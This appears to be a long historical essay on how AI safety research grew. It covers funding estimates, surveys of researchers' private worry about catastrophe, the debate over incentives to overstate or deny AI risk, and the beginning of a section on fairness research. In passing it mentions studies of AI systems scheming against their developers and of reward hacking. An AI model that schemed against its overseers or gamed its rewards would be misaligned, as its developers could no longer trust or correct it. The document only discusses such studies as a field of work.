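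Companies also hired safety researchers, though very few at first. At the end of 2016, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with seven research fellows, was still the largest technical group. One of Anthropic's co-founders remembers asking advisers in 2016 how someone who was not especially good at mathematics could help with AI safety. Some said he would need to be very good at decision theory, and others doubted that any dramatic AI was coming, but OpenAI told him it could use an engineer.

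Amodei moved to OpenAI and started a safety team there. According to the co-founders, that team also did much of the work on making language models larger, partly to forecast progress and partly because small models were not capable enough to learn properly from human feedback. People who joined to work on safety could therefore share the credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI famous, so they gave up much less than someone who left mainstream research to write about superintelligence.

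Open Philanthropy's fellowships brought people in earlier in their careers. Stipends and research allowances for the eight students chosen in 2019 came to about $400,000 a year, a small sum for a large foundation. Fewer than one applicant in 20 succeeded that year, and about one in 38 the next. A fellowship this hard to get would look good on a CV even to a hiring committee with no interest in AI risk. Karnofsky had complained that the field offered little incentive to engage, and the fellowship created one without requiring universities to change how they judged candidates.

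### How much money there was

Seb Farquhar, who worked on the subject for the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated in early 2017 how much organisations were spending on reducing the risk from superintelligent machines. The first three columns of figures cover technical research, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Academia | Industry | Non-profits | Strategy, ethics, outreach and other | Total |
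|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 2016 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Farquhar left out research on verification and similar subjects by people who were not thinking about superintelligence. He calculated the industry figures by guessing how many people worked on safety and multiplying by $300,000. This exaggerates the growth, because several researchers moved from non-profits to companies, where they cost far more without necessarily doing more.

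Even so, university spending on this research grew from essentially nothing in 2014 to more than a million dollars in 2016. Sutskever's pay at OpenAI in 2016 was more than a quarter of Farquhar's total for worldwide spending on AI safety. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that companies invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI that year, roughly 4,000 to 6,000 times Farquhar's total. Almost anyone qualified to do safety research could have earned more by working on something else.

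Farquhar's series ends there, but funding kept growing. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years for a new centre on technology and security policy. That is $11 million a year, more than Farquhar had forecast for the entire field in 2017, although much of the centre's work had nothing to do with superintelligence. By 2024 the main funders of AI safety were giving a total of roughly $110 million a year. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, according to Manifund, a platform for charitable funding. About 600 people were then working full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from about 100.

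These later figures use broader definitions than Farquhar's, so they are not directly comparable. They are also of little help in understanding the choices people faced before 2020. Someone who entered the field in 2016 was joining a profession with a few dozen members and two or three important donors, and could not have known that it would grow this much.

### Paid to research, seldom to warn

Very little of the early AI safety funding went to telling the public about the danger. Of the $6.6 million that Farquhar counted for 2016, outreach received $170,000, or less than 3%. He thought organisations were being cautious because they feared presenting the issue badly. He forecast that outreach would receive $1.1 million in 2017, but that technical research would still receive five times as much.

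Blunt warnings sometimes attracted funding. Oxford attributed the growth of Bostrom's institute partly to his book, and Musk's programme helped to fund a new policy centre that Oxford ran with Cambridge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Yudkowsky, was not known for careful language, had a budget of $1.75 million in 2016. But Bostrom already ran an institute devoted to the subject, and Yudkowsky had founded one. A machine learning student who imitated them would have had few places to apply, whereas one who worked on reward hacking could apply to Berkeley, DeepMind, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy.

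The same preference for careful language shaped the Future of Life Institute's second conference, at Asilomar in January 2017. The psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex attended, and his *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) calls it "a coming-out party for AI safety research". He writes that the organisers placed an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days on weapons, biased algorithms and unemployment, which let researchers tell their friends they had come for the other sessions. Several well-known sceptics heard prestigious colleagues call for "breaking the taboo" on safety research, to applause, and heard others talk about the lucrative grants they had won.

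One speaker told a story about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his AI safety research from his professor, then discovered that the professor was secretly studying it too. The story is second-hand and names nobody, and a speaker who wanted to break a taboo had a motive to tell it. But the audience evidently found it believable, even though Hinton, LeCun and thousands of others had signed a letter in favour of such research two years earlier. The blogger thought the conference had been very good at convincing everyone present that they all valued the work, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

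## Did researchers privately worry more than they said?

In the story told at Asilomar, a professor and a postdoctoral researcher hid the same interest from each other. This is a very small case of pluralistic ignorance, in which people underestimate how many others share their view. If such cases were common in machine learning, the field's public silence about AI risk is poor evidence of what its members thought.

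In the best-known study of pluralistic ignorance, published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked 132 Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. As a group they must have been wrong, because the average student's comfort is the average of everyone's own.

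To show the same thing in machine learning, a study would have to measure what researchers privately believe, what they say in public, and what they think their colleagues believe. Suppose 40% privately think AI could cause a catastrophe, 5% say so publicly, and the typical researcher guesses that 10% of colleagues think so. The gap between 40% and 5% would show that people were keeping quiet, and the gap between 40% and 10% would show pluralistic ignorance. If the typical guess were also 40%, people would be keeping quiet for some other reason, such as fear of blame for a false alarm.

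Even these three numbers could mislead if someone collected them too late. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), a modelling paper that draws on the Princeton research, reports that when Prentice and Miller went back to students in December, the men had tended to adopt the attitude they thought everyone else had. The women mostly kept their doubts, went on drinking and felt alienated. A researcher who first surveyed the men in December would have found little hidden disagreement, even though the men had come to agree partly because they misjudged what others thought. Some AI researchers who sincerely disbelieved the warnings could have come to that view in a similar way.

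### Confidential answers, 2016 to 2019

The surveys of the 2010s mainly measured private belief. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), because some people worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. Dafoe and Russell later used the survey to argue against Oren Etzioni.

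*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger survey, which Katja Grace led in May and June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong opinions about it would not be especially likely to take part, and the answers were confidential.

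Grace and her colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%. The medians for the other outcomes were 10% for bad, 20% for neutral, 25% for good and 20% for extremely good. (They don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer to a separate item.)

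The 5% assumes that such machines exist. Taken together, the respondents' forecasts gave a 50% chance that they would exist within 45 years. Someone who held both of these typical views would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from machines built by 2061 at

0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

or one in 40. That is still a large number for human extinction, and few mainstream researchers were mentioning anything like it in public in 2016.

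Other answers were much closer to what the sceptics were saying openly. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced machine could do great harm by pursuing the wrong objective. About 70% thought it pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. But 63% rated working on this problem now as "less valuable" or "much less valuable" than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% chose either of the "more valuable" options. Andrew Ng had said roughly the same in public when he compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars.

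The two camps' public positions were also closer than they sounded. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarised the blog post that listed researchers who took superintelligence seriously. According to the post, sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic, but sceptics put more stress on not panicking and believers on starting. A researcher who privately agreed with Russell's argument but saw no hurry could have repeated either position without hiding anything.

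In the 2016 survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues approached authors from the same two conferences and some of the 2016 participants. Of those who responded, 68% wanted more priority for AI safety, which was defined more broadly than in 2016.

Zhang and her colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems with AI. One was "value alignment", or making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Researchers rated it as less important than the American public did. They were more concerned than the public about failures in critical AI systems and about bias in criminal justice. These confidential answers showed no sign that the field was hiding a great fear of uncontrollable machines.

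The 25 conversations that Karnofsky and his staff held in the spring of 2016 are a rougher measure of private opinion, but they let researchers explain themselves. They were confidential, so a researcher who was afraid of colleagues' opinions could speak fairly freely. The staff spoke to "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers. If that means two, and the other ten of the 35 people they had approached were all equally sceptical, the share of strong sceptics would have been

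(2 + 10) / 35 ≈ 0.34

Even on that pessimistic assumption, about two-thirds of the people approached were not strongly opposed. But most of those who talked had not thought much about the subject, so they can't have been hiding a well-developed fear of it. They were mildly sympathetic, and nobody had asked for their opinion before.

### Guessing what colleagues think

The most direct test was a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what percentage of their colleagues they thought would agree. They were looking for cases in which the field misjudged its own views. The earlier, longer version of the paper (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the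 example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because they think the community doesn't value it.

The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. The analysis covers 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, or about 5% of everyone who qualified. The statements included one on catastrophe, and respondents did predict their colleagues' answers to it:

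| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| This century, AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
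| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

The method could evidently detect pluralistic ignorance. Two-thirds of respondents thought most of their field's research was dubious, but on average they expected only about half to say so. They also underestimated how many colleagues expected AI to transform society. However, more than a third of the field considered catastrophe plausible, and respondents estimated that share almost exactly.

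An accurate average can hide a lot of inaccurate people, however. Respondents made their predictions by choosing one of five ranges, and Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint. Suppose that a third of them had chosen 0–20% and the rest had chosen 40–60%. The average prediction would have been

(10 + 50 + 50) / 3 ≈ 37

although nobody had chosen the range that contained the true figure. Something like this happened with another statement, on whether governments should regulate NLP. There, 41% agreed and the average prediction was not far off, but 31% of respondents had expected agreement of no more than 20%. A researcher who makes that mistake about catastrophe may keep quiet, and it is no help to them that someone else is overestimating.

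The result also came too late to settle what happened in the 2010s. By 2022 several companies had safety teams, people had argued publicly about AI risk for a decade, and researchers could get a rough sense of their colleagues' views much more easily than when David Krueger joined his laboratory in 2013. If there was pluralistic ignorance then, it may have disappeared before anyone measured it.

Some people outside the field may have misjudged it more than its members did. A member of the survey team announced the results in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post for readers interested in AI risk. One reader replied that they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic.

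### What the answers can't show

Established researchers were less likely to answer these surveys. Grace and colleagues compared their respondents with a random sample of non-respondents, who had been in the field longer (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had more citations (about 4,500, against 2,700). Grace's team considered the differences small, and found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. But that doesn't show that eminent researchers were equally worried about it. Zhang and colleagues also heard less from researchers with stronger publication records. The missing people were disproportionately those who write references and sit on hiring committees, so their opinions mattered most to a student deciding whether to speak up.

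The NLP survey overrepresented people living in the United States, who made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

The wording of survey questions may matter even more. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The questions are nearly the same, but the answers were 45 and 122 years. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 77 years, the difference between a 5% and a 3% chance of extinction doesn't deserve much weight.

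The statement about nuclear-level catastrophe drew many complaints. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed with a milder version, which suggests that the 36% agreement rate understates serious concern. Others were thinking of a faulty warning system that misleads people during an international crisis, which has little to do with machines escaping control. "Plausible" is also vague. One reader of the announcement suggested that it might mean a probability of 1% or more to some people, and to others only that they would accept it as the plot of a film.

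Confidentiality doesn't guarantee sincerity either. Michael and his colleagues advised treating the answers as something between belief and signalling, because a respondent may agree with a statement to side with a camp or to push back against what seems to be the prevailing opinion. Such signalling could exaggerate worry as easily as hide it.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who works on safety, raised a different objection, based on his own experience. He and a co-author had written that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" in the field, and that researchers often derided discussion of superintelligence as unserious. A reader pointed out that this seemed to conflict with the 2016 survey, in which most respondents had called Russell's problem important. The co-author replied that researchers can agree that an argument points to an important problem without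 thinking that people should be working on it now, and that surveys don't always capture how researchers feel about a subject or the people who study it.

This is one researcher's impression of his field, but the 2016 answers fit it well. A professor could call Russell's problem moderately important, rate work on it as less valuable than other work, and advise a promising student to choose something else. The student would feel discouraged, and the survey would still count the professor among the 70%. A better way to learn about careers would have been to ask whether respondents would take on a doctoral student who wanted to study the problem, or what they would think of a job candidate who had publicly warned about it.

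### Changing one's mind quietly

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that AI researchers who became convinced of the danger usually didn't tell their colleagues, which could explain how a field could become more worried without appearing to. He was replying to a suggestion that researchers failed to understand the danger because their salaries depended on not understanding it. Bensinger thought this was a small part of the explanation, because researchers could discuss AGI far more than they did without coming close to losing their jobs, and many had other attractive offers.

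He gave three reasons for this. AGI sounds weird, and nobody wants to sound like a weird outsider. Colleagues may take the subject as an attack on the field. And most scientists aren't used to forecasting a technology decades ahead or to holding back research because of its long-term effects. Someone who finds such ideas natural therefore has no respectable tradition to appeal to and tends to feel nervous and alone.

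Suppose 30 researchers in a department of 100 have become worried about AI risk, but only three have said so. Anyone who judges opinion by what they hear will conclude that the worry is rare, and the next person to be convinced will have the same reason to keep quiet as the first 30. Because colleagues hear the arguments from only three people, fewer of them will be convinced, so private opinion can keep changing for years, but only slowly.

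Bensinger also described researchers as wanting both to play up AI, so their work sounds important, and to play it down, so they sound serious. He thought they escaped this conflict by being vague, for example by saying that the large effects would come "someday", or by arguing about whether "AGI" was the right term.

Bensinger was campaigning for people to take the danger more seriously, so the explanation that many researchers secretly agreed was convenient for him. The NLP survey is evidence against part of that explanation, since by 2022 researchers' guesses about their colleagues' worry were right on average. But Bensinger also believed that many researchers had not heard the case for concern in any detail, which agrees with what Karnofsky's staff found in 2016. People can know that a third of their colleagues consider a catastrophe plausible without ever having heard one of them explain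 why. In Grace's survey, though, 39% said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence might arrive, so ignorance was far from universal.

He recommended speaking bluntly. He argued that Elon Musk's remark about summoning a demon broke the silence in 2014 because journalists waited for a backlash that never properly came. Stephen Hawking's careful article that year had not broken it, he thought, because it sounded as if the subject required caution. Musk may have made the subject easier to mention, but the researchers who made safety work respectable over the next two years did so by avoiding that sort of language.

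### Opinion since then

Grace and others repeated their survey in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The median respondent again put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 5%, as AlexChalk (2025) notes in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The typical private estimate had hardly moved in seven years, while public warnings had gone from rare to routine. We would expect this if many researchers had been keeping a modest worry to themselves, but the two surveys had different respondents, and the first can't show why its respondents were quiet.

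More alarming figures have come from narrower groups. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a survey in which three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something like extinction. Half expected machine intelligence of that level by 2030. Epoch AI characterises the participants roughly as junior AI professionals whose opinions are fairly common in AI safety. They also chose to enter a forecasting exercise, so their answers can't represent the whole field.

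Some insiders say that people in AI still voice more fear in private than in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Coxon was in a position to hear such conversations, but he was describing two companies and had just left one of them in protest.

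Two months later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2016, Grace's respondents only had to say whether society should put more effort into safety research. That effort would have done most of them no harm and might have brought some of them a grant, whereas a slowdown would restrict their own field's work.

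## By the late 2010s, who gained from overstating or denying the danger?

By 2019 some people earned their living from the idea that advanced AI was dangerous, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the danger. Companies and researchers who made money from AI had a reason to play it down. An accusation against either group can sound convincing if it leaves out the other group's motives. A fairer approach is to ask the same questions about both: who paid them, what the funders rewarded, and whether their claims changed when the rewards did.

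### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused people of exaggerating. She was criticizing short timelines, such as the claim that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, rather than warnings in general. But a danger 15 years away is a much better reason to give money now than one a century away.

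Taylor began by arguing that optimists raise more money than doubters, and that an AI project looks more valuable if AI can succeed soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. By her figure, the European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, but it did not produce the simulation.

Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to create AI. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department began a large programme of its own. The Japanese project missed many of its goals. In 1992 the New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately admitted colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more government support. Taylor thought some conversations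 about AI risk were similar. People told her that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI carelessly, so more careful people had to build it first.

She also explained why nobody would correct an exaggerated forecast. Some people kept their evidence secret, saying that publishing it would help others build AGI sooner. When she described one such organisation to a colleague, he admiringly called it "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it.

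Taylor's other reason was that the field treated doubters badly. Besides Hubert Dreyfus, she cited Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had argued since 2012 that deep learning lacked ways to reason logically or represent causes. In 2018 Marcus pointed out that Yoshua Bengio now seemed to agree with him. Yann LeCun replied that he and Bengio were at least trying to solve the problem, and a DeepMind scientist told Marcus to submit papers to conferences instead of writing for the New Yorker. Taylor argued that if critics must always bring a solution, every acceptable criticism comes with a new proposal for building AGI, and the public hears only reasons why AGI might come soon.

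She concluded that stated timelines would tend to be too short. She thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying, and she did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away.

Her premise about money was correct, at least for the field's largest donor. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would be developed within 20 years. He wrote that if he had thought the chance negligible, Open Philanthropy would still have worked on the subject but made it a lower priority. Anyone who persuaded him that such AI might be near therefore helped bring money into the field. But a 10% chance was enough for him to make it a high priority, and he also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away.

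### The replies

Taylor posted the essay on a forum where many readers took short timelines seriously, and several of them objected. One agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said most people they knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits. Another reader answered that non-profits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because they sell advice, and people will want guidance on a technology with great opportunities and great risks.

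This argument is a good answer to the claim that non-profits are disinterested, but it gives little support to Taylor's conclusion. A think tank can advertise its services just as well by warning about biased algorithms or unemployment, neither of which requires AGI to be close.

Other readers thought Taylor had misjudged the field. In their experience, most researchers believed AGI was far away and associated short timelines with hype. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis had both said in December 2018 that AGI was nowhere close. Hassabis's statement is awkward for the essay because he ran a company devoted to building AGI and so had an interest in making it sound near.

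One reader suggested that the most convenient belief for an AI researcher was that AGI was unrealistic or very distant, but that narrower AI would have profound effects. A researcher who believed this could think of their work as important without having to consider whether it might be catastrophic.

According to one reply, people disliked Marcus's comment because he seemed to be claiming credit for an idea that many of them already held. Zachary Lipton, a professor whom Taylor had quoted among the critics, replied that she had left out some context and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Many of Marcus's critics agreed with him about deep learning and were annoyed that he implied otherwise, whereas the AI researchers who attacked Dreyfus in the 1960s thought he was wrong about what computers could do.

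Readers also defended secrecy. One argued that openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible would have had downsides, and that the same could be true of AGI. But another pointed out that someone with secret reasons for a forecast can still publish it and say how much it depends on those reasons, so outsiders can discount it as they see fit.

The most damaging objection was that somebody could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Taylor accepted that people feel pressure to agree with mainstream opinion, which favoured fairly long timelines, and said that one could model this alongside the other pressures, but she had not done so in the essay. Without estimating the strength of the pressures on each side, she could not know whether forecasts would be too short or too long.

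Six years later, a participant who had also been sceptical of the hype returned to the discussion and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects. People who talked AI up in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that most people underrated it. They may still have been biased, since people with something to sell are sometimes right. But the outcome is evidence against the claim that incentives had made forecasts in general too short. If anything, the typical forecast of 45 years in Grace's 2016 survey now looks too long.

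### One large donor and a small community

Three years before Taylor's essay, Karnofsky expected that people whom Open Philanthropy paid to discuss the misuse of AI would seek attention. He also saw a risk that he and his staff there were in an "echo chamber". Their closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, might be making them too sure that AI risk was important. He didn't consider this a fatal problem, but he listed it among his reservations.

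Even if everyone is honest, grants can increase the number of experts who say AI risk matters. A donor who wants to understand the risk will naturally consult people who have studied it, and most of them studied it because they thought it mattered. They recommend more research, and the donor's grants pay for more researchers, who then tell the next donor that the subject matters.

The small number of donors made this problem worse. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of only one other private funder of similar size, Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* identifies the second-largest funder as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started making grants in 2019, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, with a median of $25,000 for AI safety, which suited individuals. But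 about 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so a researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down could apply elsewhere, but not always to an independent funder.

A field with one main donor will tend to agree with that donor, alarmist or not. Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a catastrophic AI accident was not very likely overall, and he disliked exaggerated press coverage, so predicting certain doom would probably not have pleased him. The largest AI risk grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2019 was for the Georgetown centre, which did not work mainly on superintelligence. Open Philanthropy also gave its AI fellows "a broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. Researchers were rewarded for taking the subject seriously, which they could do without exaggerating. But a grantee who concluded that the whole subject was a mistake would have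 found it hard to ask for a renewal.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the AI safety community as it was by 2025, when Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The community trained its own researchers, found them funding from a tight circle of donors, and often published their work on its own forums. Many members lived, worked and socialised together in the San Francisco area or London. David Krueger had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, and a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

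Mainstream academics helped cause this isolation. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off such research as "very fringe". Researchers whom a field ignores have good reason to set up their own institutions, but then fewer outsiders check their work. A group of researchers warned in 2025 that this might be happening in the study of whether AI systems scheme against their developers. A small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AGI soon had written most of the alarming papers. The critics compared them to the scientists who taught apes sign language 50 years earlier and saw more in the apes' behaviour than was there.

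By 2025 the field was much richer and more popular than in 2019, so Transformer is only a rough guide to the earlier period. It is also part of the system it criticises, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder. It still published the criticism, but a grantee risks much less by asking safety researchers to be more rigorous than by arguing that they have nothing to worry about.

### The rewards of doubt

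The argument about denial starts from a premise similar to Taylor's. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that AI researchers' and executives' salaries, prestige, shares and future opportunities depend on the unobstructed development of AI. If they admit that AI might be dangerous, they may bring on regulation, delays or even a ban, so he argues that they will find the danger very hard to accept. Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher and computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

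He has some direct experience of this pressure. In 2016 he and a co-author published a paper on how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI, and some senior researchers contacted them, worried that such a paper could hurt funding for AI research. He does not name the researchers or say that they threatened anyone. He says he has also heard people object to discussing AI risk because they do not want to anger important AI researchers who might retaliate, but he gives no example of retaliation.

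In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, looked for signs of politicised scepticism, meaning doubt that someone expresses in public for a purpose other than improving understanding. His model is the tobacco industry. He found that people sometimes used scepticism about superintelligence politically, but much less than scepticism about climate change. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation and funding, and he found hints of the same thing at technology companies.

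The evidence for even this much was thin. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had both dismissed fears of superintelligence, and both companies had reason to dislike regulation. But the suggestion that Zuckerberg did so to protect his business came from an outside observer, and Baum says it may be conjecture. Sceptics weren't paying for advertising campaigns, and most of those Baum discusses had no apparent ties to industry. He also thought that academics had less need to defend AI in 2018 than after the AI winters, because its value was now obvious and they could easily find jobs. A survey of 45 projects trying to build AGI found only two that dismissed concerns about its risks.

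No major government was close to restricting AGI research in 2018, so fear of regulation was presumably weak, and a researcher with valuable shares had little to lose by admitting that AGI might one day be dangerous. Baum expected companies to become more motivated to deny the danger if AGI became profitable. But he also saw that they might instead express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, which is close to what critics later accused AI companies of doing. If a company has a financial reason to say either thing, we can't infer much from its finances about whether it is sincere.

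Individual researchers' views did not track their rewards very closely. LeCun's scepticism suited his position at Facebook, but he did not change his views when worrying became respectable. Bengio changed his despite having decades of work to defend. Shane Legg already held his short timelines when they made him look ridiculous and he had no company to fund. These are famous people with unusually secure positions or unusually strong opinions, though, and a junior researcher might have been easier to influence.

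### "Denialism" and "scam"

Yampolskiy sorts sceptics into six kinds: people who are not experts in AI, experts in the wrong part of it, professional sceptics who question everything, people who haven't read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the arguments, and people with a conflict of interest or a bias. He leaves no place for a competent researcher who has read the best arguments and still finds them unconvincing. He calls sceptics very smart and ethical people, but he thinks it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the literature and stay unconvinced, which would make continued doubt a sign that something has gone wrong with the doubter.

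His term "AI risk denial" has the same problem. He defines it as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, by which he mainly means the consensus of the AI safety community. But people usually join that community because they already believe in the danger, so their agreement is weak evidence for it. When he considers the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried, he disputes the figures and then replies that voting can't settle a scientific fact. That is fair, but it applies equally to a vote among safety researchers. Baum, who was also concerned about superintelligence, wrote that there was no consensus.

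Yampolskiy is more careful in places. He reserves "denialism" for people who reject even the risks of existing systems, and considers "skepticism" a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, since nobody can yet test one. He also admits that he would benefit if AI safety flourished as a field. But elsewhere he uses "denialism" more loosely, and one remedy he takes from Baum is to "create reputation costs" for misinformation. Krueger and others had suffered similar damage to their reputations for taking the danger seriously. Damaging sceptics' reputations might make more people say that AI is dangerous, but observers would then have less reason to believe they meant it.

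Taylor also assumed too much in using the word "scam". She was describing mostly unconscious bias, and one reader complained that she was treating an honest mistake as a lie. Tobacco companies earned words like these because they knew their public claims were false. Showing the same about AI researchers on either side would require evidence that they privately believed something different from what they said. Surveys from the period show only modest worry in private, and Taylor identified no forecasters who secretly expected AGI to be far away.

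### Which pressure was larger?

The sums of money on each side were very unequal. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. This is a rough estimate, based largely on Open Philanthropy's grants. Even if the whole sum had gone on salaries of $300,000, the low end of what big technology companies paid newcomers, it would have covered only

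40,000,000 / 300,000 ≈ 133 people

That is less than a tenth of the number of people Grace's team had contacted for the 2016 survey. Companies were investing hundreds of times as much in AI, but most of that money paid for better products, not for anyone to deny that AI was dangerous. An engineer could build those products without giving any opinion about AGI.

A typical machine learning researcher in 2019 therefore faced more pressure to play down the danger than to overstate it, but that pressure was not mainly financial. Colleagues' opinions probably mattered more than company shares did. Employers seldom asked about extinction, and a researcher could usually satisfy everyone by not mentioning it. Such a researcher could have gained from safety research only by winning one of a few posts or grants, and would have gained little from an alarming public statement.

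Inside the safety community, people had more to gain from overstating the danger than from denying it. Someone who worked at a non-profit devoted to AI risk and decided that AGI was centuries away would have lost the reason for their job and might have disappointed most of their friends. The financial pressure was weaker for people with technical skills, who could often earn more at a technology company, and probably stronger for those who worked on strategy or outreach and had fewer alternatives.

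Money does not seem to have drawn most of them in. Todd (2021), in *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, estimated that AI risk received about 10% of the effective altruism movement's funding in 2019, while global health received 44%. The movement's workers favoured AI much more than its donors did. The comparison is imperfect because global health charities spend a lot on medicines and mosquito nets as well as staff, but it fits the impression that people joined because they were already worried.

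If so, the pressure to overstate the danger was weaker for people deciding whether to join than for members who were having second thoughts. It also depended on the audience, because the main donor disliked sensational publicity. In 2019, a safety researcher had more to gain by making the danger sound near and serious to colleagues than to a newspaper.

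## Did people who warned of present harms face the same incentives?

Other researchers in the 2010s warned about AI that was already in use, including biased algorithms, police surveillance and drones, so critics could not dismiss their concerns as science fiction. If computer scientists or technology companies punished anyone who said that AI did harm, these researchers' careers should have suffered as much as those of people who worried about extinction.

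### Fairness research finds a home

In the best-known study, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection from pictures of members of parliament, sorted the faces using a dermatologists' scale of skin types, and compared the error rates for each group. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

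The study named the companies, which were Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm behind Face++. By August 2018 all three had released new versions. The gap between the best- and worst-classified groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft's program, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM's.

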